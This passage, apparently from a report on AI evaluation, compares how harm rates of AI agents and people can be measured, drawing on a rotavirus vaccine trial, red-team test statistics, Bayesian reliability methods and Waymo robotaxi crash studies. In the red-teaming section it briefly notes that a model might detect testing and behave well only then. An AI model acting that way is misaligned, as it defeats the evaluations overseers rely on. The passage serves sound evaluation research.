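The 2008 rule looks excessive in hindsight, but nobody could have known the results without running some of the trials. The trials' methods may be more useful for AI agents than their limits. To get more evidence from each renewal, a clinic could test the prescription agent mostly on patients who have kidney disease or take many medicines, for whom serious errors are most likely.

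### A vaccine trial with 70,000 infants

RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, reached the US market in 1998. Studies before its approval had not linked it to intussusception, a rare condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. After approval, surveillance found about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Companies typically test a new vaccine on 5,000 to 10,000 people, too few to detect a risk that small.

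Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq. It ran a much larger trial, which Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) describe in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*. Half of the infants received the vaccine and half a placebo. To pass, the vaccine had to meet two conditions:

- At no time during the trial could vaccinated infants have significantly more cases of intussusception than the others. An independent board checked this after every case.
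- At the end, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk could not extend above 10.

A limit of 10 seems very lenient. At the background rate that Merck assumed, a tenfold risk would have meant about 13 extra cases per 10,000 infants, far more than the one extra case per 10,000 that led to RotaShield's withdrawal. Heyse and colleagues explain that Merck chose 10 because it expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants in the weeks after each dose. The European Medicines Agency's objection to margins based on what a practical trial can test would apply here.

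Most of the protection came from the first condition. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had at least an 85% chance of triggering an early stop, partly because the board looked separately at the first week after each dose, when RotaShield had been most dangerous. A harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering an early stop.

Merck planned to enroll 60,000 infants and then add groups of 10,000 until the result was clear, up to 100,000. It needed one extra group. A trial with its size fixed in advance would have needed about 85,000 infants.

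In *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human–bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006), Vesikari, Matson and colleagues reported that six vaccinated infants and five in the comparison group had intussusception within 42 days of a dose. The relative risk, adjusted for the trial's design, was 1.6, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.4. So the vaccine passed, although the trial could not rule out a sixfold increase in risk. The vaccine also cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%, which made some remaining uncertainty easier to accept.

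The newer rotavirus vaccines seem to carry a small risk of intussusception. According to Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine and Intussusception*, later surveillance suggested one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants. That would mean at most two extra cases among the roughly 34,000 infants who received the vaccine in Merck's trial. Regulators had asked for more studies after approval, and there was hardly any other way to assess risks this small.

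An AI agent's developer can copy the trial's stopping rule more easily than its size. The clinics could review each serious error as it happened and stop the trial if the agent had made significantly more than the clinicians. But Merck knew which harm to look for, because another vaccine had already caused it.

### Turning the cost of a mistake into a number of tests

A 95% confidence level is a convention that does not depend on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous system. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) proposes a way to account for how bad that mistake would be in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI model do something harmful.

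The method compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe and produces harm in a share *p* of tests, or it is acceptable and does so half as often. If *n* independent tests produce no harm, the odds that the model is unsafe become:

odds before testing × [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one. The developer should then release the model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the odds were even before testing, the clean tests have to reduce them by a factor of 100, which takes about 9.2/*p* tests.

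| Unsafe harm rate | Clean tests needed at a cost ratio of 100 | Clean tests needed by the rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 29,956 |

AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is too small to meet the stricter standard for any row. A model that produced harm once in 1,000 tests would have a 59% chance of producing none in 520. Kaur still considers such tests useful, because 520 clean results are good evidence that harm is rarer than 1 in 100.

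The required number of tests depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, so even a large change in the ratio has a modest effect. For an unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000, raising the ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the number of tests by half, from about 92,000 to about 138,000. Other assumptions matter as much. With the ratio at 100, about 48,000 tests would be enough if the developer thought beforehand that the model had a 10% chance of being unsafe instead of 50%. If the developer kept the 50% estimate but an acceptable model produced harm a tenth as often as an unsafe one, instead of half as often, about 51,000 tests would be enough.

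The figures also apply only if no test produces harm. In 92,097 tests, a model with the acceptable rate of 1 in 20,000 would produce harm 4.6 times on average and would have only a 1% chance of producing none. Kaur's numbers therefore show how many harm-free tests would be convincing, but not how many tests would give an acceptable model a good chance of approval. Each harm that appears doubles the odds that the model is unsafe, and offsetting it takes about 14,000 more harm-free tests.

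Red-team tests are rarely independent, because testers often write many versions of the same request. If the requests come in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. By that correction, 92,097 tests would count as about 48,000 independent ones.

The tests also may not resemble ordinary use. Kaur found that the requests in two common test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to real users' messages. The test requests may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

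More skilled testers can reduce the number of tests needed. If a team of experts breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, each campaign that fails to break a model cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine, so three failed campaigns would replace the 92,097 tests. The campaigns must be independent, and a hundred attempts within one campaign count as a single trial. The developer also has to know both success rates, which means trying the same methods on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. A model that detects the test and behaves well only during it would undermine the result, however skilled the team was.

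### Can milder events stand in for serious ones?

Kalra and Paddock found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The same test for reported crashes would take 1.6 million miles without a crash, because reported crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths on US roads.

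For the prescription agent, a clinic could compare minor errors, such as renewing a drug for slightly too long, instead of serious ones. If both the agent and the clinicians make 20 minor errors for every serious one, the clinic could multiply the margin by 20, which would reduce the trial from 785,000 renewals per group to about 39,000.

The saving depends entirely on that ratio. If the agent made one serious error for every ten minor ones, instead of every twenty, it would make 12 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, but the clinic would estimate only 6 from the minor errors. The clinic still has to count some serious errors, because it can't check the ratio any other way.

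Diabetes treatment shows how a reasonable proxy can fail. In the ACCORD trial, which the FDA cites as one reason for its 2008 rule, 257 patients died with intensive treatment to lower blood sugar and 203 with standard treatment. Doctors might have expected intensive treatment to save lives, because lowering blood sugar reduces some complications.

Some proxies are even harder to interpret. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, argue against basing safety claims on the trend in disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from a self-driving car. The equivalent for the prescription agent would be the share of requests it passes to a clinician. That share could fall because the agent has become more capable or merely because it has become more confident.

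An update can change the ratio of minor to serious errors without anyone noticing. Developers tend to fix the errors they see most often, so a new version may make half as many minor errors and just as many serious ones. Minor errors can also come in batches, and a thousand copies of one formatting mistake are little help in estimating how often the agent misses kidney failure.

### Can simulation supply the missing cases?

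In a simulation, a developer can present dangerous situations as often as it likes. The usual method is importance sampling, which tests rare but dangerous cases more often than they occur in practice and then gives their results less weight in the estimate. Suppose again that all serious errors occur in the difficult tenth of renewals. Testing the agent and the clinicians only on those would cut the required sample from 785,000 to about 78,500 per group.

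The clinic would still have to know how common difficult renewals are. If they make up 20% of requests instead of the estimated 10%, the agent's real error rate is twice the estimate. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such methods typically require detailed data or validated models of the world. For example, a simulated patient who always tells the truth about their other medicines would hide an important source of errors.

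Updates to an agent are less of a problem for simulation than for real trials, because a developer can run the same cases on every version. However, if the developer also uses the results to adjust the agent, after several rounds it may improve on the simulated cases but not on others. An independent body could prevent this by testing the agent on cases kept secret from the developer.

Dependence between cases is harder to deal with. A computer can generate a million simulated patients overnight, but if they all come from the same fifty templates, a flaw in one template affects 20,000 of them. The number of cases then makes the estimate look much more certain than it is.

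### Starting from what is already known

Unlike the rule of three, which uses only the test results, Bayesian methods also use earlier evidence, such as how the developer designed and checked the system. But when the test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the assessor's initial beliefs, and it's hard to justify a precise probability for every possible failure rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor might say only, "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver." The method then considers every set of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses whichever gives the least favorable conclusion. Let θ be the assessor's initial confidence that the system meets a target failure rate ε, and let *p* be the higher rate that the test must rule out. With no failures, 95% confidence takes about:

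*n* = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] ÷ (*p* − ε)

The table shows Zhao and colleagues' results for road deaths, and the results of applying the same formula to the prescription agent's limit of 7 errors per 10,000. In both cases the target is 100 times stricter than the limit.

| Method | Miles without a death | Renewals without a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 275 million | 4,300 |
| Conservative, starting 90% confident | 69 million | 1,100 |
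| Conservative, starting 10% confident | 476 million | 7,400 |

Most of the assurance comes from the assessor's initial confidence, so that confidence needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that engineers can check by conventional methods. For the prescription agent, this might be a fixed rule that blocks certain drugs when a kidney test is abnormal. If the assessor is wrong, the shorter test gives little protection. An agent that made 15 errors per 10,000 renewals would have about a one-in-five chance of completing 1,100 without an error.

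The advantage can also disappear once failures occur. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, self-driving cars have killed 43 people and the developer wants to show that they are 20% safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's approach requires about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method, starting from 90% confidence, requires 79 billion because the deaths are strong evidence against the initial belief.

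Some statisticians object to building any pessimism into estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because deliberately cautious figures can cause mistakes in later calculations. That is good advice for a clinic choosing between two agents, which needs honest estimates of both. But a regulator often gets its evidence from a developer that wants approval, and in that case it makes sense to disregard beliefs that the developer can't support.

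Even the conservative method can be too optimistic if its other assumptions are wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that wrongly assuming test results are independent can make safety claims dangerously optimistic, although in some cases the error hardly matters. It also finds that a system with no failures can deserve less confidence than one with a few. If results tend to repeat, a long run without failures may just be one lucky result repeated many times.

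Poor records cause a similar problem. Salako and Muhammad consider software that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a real danger. They show that if the records count failures without separating the two kinds, even an assessor who tries to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A clinic's records should likewise distinguish a dangerous renewal from a safe request that the agent needlessly passed to a clinician.

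After an update, the old version's record is useful evidence about the new one only to the extent that the assessor is confident the update made nothing worse. Suppose a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles without a death, and its developer then changes the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more testing. Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs another 19 million miles if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80% confident. The last figure is higher than the original version's because the strong initial belief applied only to the old software.

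By the same calculation, the prescription agent would need about 300 more renewals without a serious error at 99% confidence, and about 2,700 at 80%. The clinics could complete either number in a day or two, so frequent updates need not make testing impractical. But the agent would have only about a 20% chance of completing 2,700 renewals without a serious error.

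## What has comparing robotaxis with improving drivers shown?

Robotaxis, or taxis without drivers, are the best-documented case of a machine doing the same job as people whose own tools are improving. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated as the minimum for a test based on road deaths. More and more people drive cars that can brake by themselves, so the comparison also shows how much it matters whether the human drivers have such help.

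### How much does driver assistance help?

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something. The largest studies of it come from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and US road-safety officials. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) linked equipment data on 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. For each feature, it estimated the reduction in the kind of crash that the feature is meant to prevent:

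| Feature | Type of crash | Reduction in crashes | Reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% | 55.3% |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Lane departure warning only | Leaving the road | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% | 9.2% |
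| Warning, lane keeping and lane centering | Leaving the road | 4.4% | 10.6% |

Emergency braking also improved, from a 44% reduction with older systems to 53% with newer ones. The PARTS data showed which features each car was built with, but not whether the driver had switched them on. This is not a serious problem for a baseline, which should describe how people actually drive.

According to Waymo, drivers who hit the vehicle in front account for about a quarter of crashes. Emergency braking that halves these crashes would therefore prevent about 12% of all crashes.

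Insurance data give a similar figure. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. Its sister organization, a US research group called the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes the results in *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Cars with the most basic set of features had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people. Cars with the fullest set had 39% fewer property-damage claims, but IIHS notes that these were newer cars with a better version of emergency braking, so the extra features don't account for the whole reduction.

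The average driver benefits slowly from new safety features because people keep cars for a long time. HLDI predicted that the share of registered US vehicles with emergency braking would rise from 23% in 2022 to 47% in 2027. If each equipped car has 12% fewer crashes, the average crash rate would fall by about 3% over those five years. By contrast, the AI-assisted clinicians in the prescription example cut their errors by 30% every year.

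Better cars do not guarantee a falling baseline, because other changes can outweigh the technology. *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (Axios, 2026) reported that US traffic deaths fell by 6.7% in 2025, to 1.10 per 100 million miles. But the lowest rate on record was in 2014, when far fewer cars could brake automatically.

### Comparing robotaxis with newer cars

In *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, using both an ordinary benchmark and a stricter one. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re collaborated on the study, which covered 25.3 million driverless miles.

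The outcome measured was liability claims, which people make when they believe someone else's vehicle is responsible for their injury or damage. Claims reflect fault more closely than crash counts do, because a car hit from behind at a red light seldom faces a claim. Another advantage is that the person harmed starts the record, rather than the company under study.

The first benchmark was the whole driving population. The second was people driving vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021, which typically have better safety features. Waymo gives these results, all statistically significant:

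| Type of claim | Waymo compared with all drivers | Waymo compared with drivers of 2018–2021 vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 88% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Bodily injury | 92% fewer | 90% fewer |

Comparing Waymo with drivers of newer vehicles instead of the average driver changed its result by two percentage points, but the standard it had to meet rose by more than that. Waymo had 12% as many property-damage claims as the average driver and 14% as many as drivers of newer vehicles, which implies that drivers of newer vehicles had about 14% fewer claims than average. The same calculation for injuries gives about 20% fewer. Both figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded. Waymo was far better than both groups, so it passed both comparisons, but a robotaxi that was 10% better than the average driver would have failed the comparison with drivers of newer vehicles.

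The newer-vehicle benchmark is an imperfect measure of driver assistance. People who own newer cars may also drive more carefully. Not every car from 2018 to 2021 had emergency braking, and those models are no longer new. But a much stricter benchmark would probably not have changed the result. The best-equipped Mazdas had 39% fewer property-damage claims than cars without the same features. If assisted drivers had 39% fewer claims than average, Waymo would still have about 80% fewer than the assisted drivers.

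### Results by severity

Waymo's own researchers compare its crashes with those in police records. Their peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. The largest reduction was at intersections, where collisions with other vehicles that caused an injury were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common.

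Waymo has continued the comparison on its website. The table shows its figures through June 2026, which include every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it. The intervals are calculated from the published figures and don't account for uncertainty in the human rates.

| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
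| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Airbag in the Waymo vehicle | 1.06 | 0.05 | 95% (92% to 98%) |

The first row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, but human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, a difference too large to be due to chance.

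Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes is for rear-end collisions. It had 88 with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers. In many of these, another driver ran into the Waymo car. As more human drivers get automatic emergency braking, Waymo's crash rate should fall along with theirs. An agent's measured safety can depend on the people it is compared with, which makes it harder to predict how the gap between them will change.

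### How to make the two crash rates comparable

The human figures need several adjustments, and some of them matter more than the age of the cars.

Waymo's human benchmark uses crashes and mileage from the areas where the company operates. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because some neighborhoods are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights each area by its share of the company's own driving. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average would be badly wrong for at least one of them.

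Waymo has to report even minor collisions to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), whereas NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore scales up the human rate for injury crashes. Without this correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates of airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage slightly in those comparisons.

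A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles in a crash, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile, not the number of crashes per mile. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure would make a robotaxi look about 1.7 times as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

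### The Insurance Institute's analysis

Researchers at IIHS handled unreported crashes differently. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that robotaxi companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged.

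Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which traveled about 50 million miles:

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate of being hit from behind did not differ significantly from that of human drivers. In Austin, its overall rate was 3% higher than theirs, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

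The judgments about police reports are subjective, so Teoh and colleagues checked them by looking for signs of police involvement, such as an investigating agency named in the report. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of those marked "no". They concluded that their method was conservative, because the police had not been involved in many of the crashes they counted. But the method also excluded the 16% of "no" crashes that showed signs of police involvement, and most crashes were marked "no". If the same percentages apply to Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of their crashes, not 64. The reduction would then be about 59%, which is smaller but still large.

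The two analyses disagree most about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers have, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Much of the difference comes from the human benchmark. Waymo's would be about 4.6 injury crashes per million miles without its correction for unreported crashes, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. In Phoenix, Waymo's uncorrected benchmark matches the IIHS figure of 1.33.

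The IIHS benchmark for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the study. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. This weighting seems fairer, but it also favors the company. The human drivers' location made a much bigger difference to the comparison than the age of their cars.

### Who supplies the evidence?

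Waymo employees wrote much of this research, and the company has an obvious interest in the results. Waymo replies that the main studies passed peer review and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The IIHS study is a stronger answer because it used its own method and reached a similar conclusion.

That study is not wholly independent, because Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers on a checklist of good practice for such comparisons. More importantly, every analysis depends on Waymo's own count of its miles. The 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage about threefold, which is hard to believe. A smaller overstatement could still matter if the gap were narrow.

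Companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for them. This is a serious gap because a company with poor results has less reason to publish. General Motors' Cruise stopped its driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early mileage figures to compare Waymo and Cruise with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Waymo's good results therefore can't be assumed to hold for robotaxis in general.

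Crashes can be compared without mileage by looking at their mix instead of their rate, as Jang (2026) did in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, using reports from all operators. In a rear-end collision between two vehicles, one hits and the other is hit, so human drivers as a group do each equally often. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only 0.12 times for every time they were hit (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45 because few crashes remained.

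This method cannot show whether robotaxis crash more or less often overall. It would also mislead if a robotaxi's sudden braking caused other drivers to hit it, though Jang found no sign of this in the data.

The companies also write the crash descriptions, which Jang used an AI model to classify. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way, apparently because it followed the company's account. Human readers may be less influenced by the company's account, but the IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of text.

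### Empty cars

Robotaxis often carry nobody, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that 28% of the driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

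Waymo replies that its injury figures include people outside its cars, and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Waymo's large reduction in crashes that set off airbags is good evidence that empty seats don't explain most of the result. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit to the public.

The comparison also depends on whether miles driven without a passenger should count. Suppose a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every two with a passenger. If it has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile driven than a private car, it has only about 73% fewer per mile of useful travel.

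Teoh and colleagues warn that more traffic could reduce or even reverse the safety benefit. Waymo answers that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but the actual threshold depends on how people would otherwise travel. A robotaxi that replaces a private car would have to drive more than five miles for each mile it replaced before the benefit disappeared, while one that replaces a train ride or a walk could add to the risk even on a short trip.

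### Fatal crashes and old benchmarks

The IIHS study found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars. This shows very little, because at the human rate Waymo's cars would have been in only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles. Over 271.3 million miles, the expected number would be about six. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

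Waymo does offer two kinds of indirect evidence about deaths. Its rate of serious injuries, a category that includes deaths, is 95% lower than that of human drivers. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation covered only crashes that people had, so it can't show whether Waymo would cause new ones.

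Another criticism is that the main benchmark covers all the cars on the road, many of them old. A person choosing between a robotaxi and a new car may care more about how those two compare. The benchmark is also a lower standard than the "careful and competent" driver in British law. Teoh and colleagues say that having fewer crashes than people does not by itself make a service "safe".

Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads today. In some simulations it uses a stricter comparison, a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. It can't calculate a real-world crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

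Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions, so the totals can't show whether the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones. The company says it tests every release separately before using it.

### What carries over to software agents?

Methods from the robotaxi studies could also be used to judge other agents. A clinic could match cases by difficulty, as Waymo matches streets. Suppose again that all serious errors occur in difficult renewals, which are normally a tenth of the total. If a fifth of the agent's renewals were difficult, AI-assisted clinicians would make 8 serious errors per 10,000 on the same work, instead of their usual 4. An agent that made 6 would then be safer than the clinicians.

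Comparing the mix of errors that agents and people make could also help when a developer won't say how many tasks its agent has handled. If most of an agent's errors involved kidney disease and few of the clinicians' did, a regulator would know to investigate how the agent handles kidney disease, but wouldn't know whether the agent or the clinicians were safer overall.

Exposure is harder to measure for software than for driving. Governments already estimate how many miles people drive, but a task, unlike a mile, has no fixed size. A developer that counted each prescription renewal as three tasks instead of one (reading the record, checking the dose and issuing the prescription) would cut its agent's error rate per task by two-thirds without preventing any errors.

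Crashes are also hard to miss. Another driver, the police or an insurance company often has a record of a collision, and federal rules require robotaxi companies to report theirs. But a patient who gets the wrong drug may fall ill months later, perhaps without anyone connecting the illness with the renewal. The clinic would need auditors to look equally hard for errors by the agent and by the clinicians.

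Even for road driving, the available records are barely adequate. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The IIHS researchers want companies to report their mileage by month and place, and to say whether a human was driving.

The biggest difference may be how fast people improve. If human drivers' injury crashes fell by 6.7% a year, as US traffic deaths did in 2025, drivers would take about 25 years to reach Waymo's current rate. If crashes fell by 30% a year, like the clinicians' errors in the example, drivers would take about five.

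## Can the harm rates of AI agents and human workers be compared yet?

Office work rarely has anything like the crash records that made it possible to compare Waymo with human drivers. A developer can log every step an agent takes, but often nobody knows how many serious mistakes people make in the same job.

### What has to match

In a fair comparison, the agent and the people do the same tasks with the same tools during the same period, with a realistic amount of time for each task. Reviewers use the same definition of harm and the same unit of exposure for both.

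Matching the tasks is hard because an agent can pass the difficult ones to people. Suppose again that all serious errors occur in the difficult tenth of renewals, and that AI-assisted clinicians make 4 errors per 10,000 renewals overall. An agent passes half of the difficult requests to the clinicians and makes 3 errors on the 9,500 requests it keeps. Its rate of 3.2 per 10,000 is lower than the clinicians' 4. But the clinicians would have made only 2 errors on those 9,500 requests, and they still make 2 on the 500 they receive, so using the agent raises the total from 4 errors to 5.

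Comparing harm rates also requires a clear definition of "AI agent," but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard one. Researchers use the term for systems that call a software tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and systems that change their behavior over time. A single harm rate for "AI agents" would mix systems with very different risks.

### The missing human figures

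Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models. They concluded that the methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure how people and models differ. They also produced a checklist for designing, running and reporting such baselines.

Comparison is even harder when harms are rare, because a sample large enough to measure accuracy can be far too small to measure the rate of harm. If 50 clinicians answer 20 questions each and get 80% right, their 1,000 answers could estimate their accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points. But if AI-assisted clinicians make 4 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, a sample of 1,000 renewals would contain no serious errors about two-thirds of the time.

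Research on human error can help researchers design a test. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) summarizes some of the main findings. People become less alert during long periods of monitoring, overlook unexpected things while concentrating on something else, and gradually come to treat unsafe shortcuts as normal. Clinicians who renew prescriptions in a quiet room for a researcher will therefore probably make fewer mistakes than they do at the end of a shift. But researchers cannot derive an error rate for a particular job from these general findings.

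Employers often cannot supply the rate either. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, give four reasons why an organization may not know whether its decisions were right:

- Nobody can know, as with a defendant who might have behaved well if a judge had granted bail.
- The answer comes years later, as when a supplier turns out to be fraudulent.
- Finding out would take too much of experts' time.
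- The organization could find out, but prefers not to track its reviewers' mistakes.

Prescription renewals have some of these problems. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), clinicians in ordinary primary care often work through a queue of renewal requests and check each patient's recent test results only to a limited extent. National data on how closely they check are limited. Harm that appears months later may never be traced to the renewal.

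### Comparing people and AI without knowing the right answer

Chen and colleagues, who work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, designed the MARIA framework for organizations in this position. It estimates marginal risk without requiring anyone to know which decisions were correct. Evaluators can use three kinds of evidence:

- **Predictability:** whether a system gives the same answer when they repeat or reword a question.
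- **Capability:** how well and how quickly it does the work, including how often it agrees with human reviewers.
- **Interaction:** how it performs against another system in structured games, such as trying to change the other's mind.

They then consider one system better only if it does at least as well on every measure they chose and better on at least one. If each system does better on some measures, they have to call the two incomparable.

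Chen and colleagues tried part of the framework on the scoring of written applications. Two people normally scored each application, and a third stepped in if their scores were too far apart. The researchers asked whether an AI system could replace one of the first two. Both the people and the AI gave stable scores when they repeated the task, but they scored at systematically different levels. Human–AI pairs generally agreed less than human pairs.

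In a related study, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable result. They built a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Their system used OpenAI's GPT-4o to replace one of two people who reviewed bids for government contracts. On 200 synthetic bids, pairs of people were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human–AI pairs 2.8%. They concluded that the human–AI process was no worse and that the government could safely adopt it.

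The difference of 0.2 percentage points is too small to support a firm conclusion. It is also unclear what the percentages count, because 2.8% of 200 bids is 5.6, which isn't a whole number. If they were shares of 200 independent bids, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 3.5 points better to 3.1 points worse. The interval could be narrower because both kinds of pair reviewed the same bids, but Lee and colleagues don't report one for the difference. Detecting a true difference of 0.2 points with 80% power would require about 110,000 bids for each kind of pair.

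Lee and colleagues also set a tolerance of 5% and noted that the human–AI pairs' inconsistency rate, 2.8%, was below it. This compares the rate with a ceiling rather than with the other pairs' rate, so it is not a non-inferiority test. If the tolerance applied to the difference between the two rates, inconsistency could rise from 3% to 8% and still be acceptable.

A larger study would still measure consistency rather than safety. Two reviewers who both favor large companies will agree, and an agent that renews every prescription will agree with a careless clinician who does the same. When dangerous cases are rare, even high agreement with a perfect clinician can hide a lot of harm. An agent that made 40 serious errors per 10,000 renewals, ten times as many as the AI-assisted clinicians, could match the perfect clinician's decision 99.6% of the time.

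MARIA also assumes that the existing human process has a tolerable level of risk. That may be reasonable for scoring applications, where there may be no correct answer. For prescriptions, it assumes much of what a regulator needs to find out. Independent experts can check at least a sample of renewals against full medical records, though this is expensive.

### How reliable are agents?

Researchers know much more about the agents' side of the comparison. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one involving airline customer service and the other web research and work with files. They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail. They used twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

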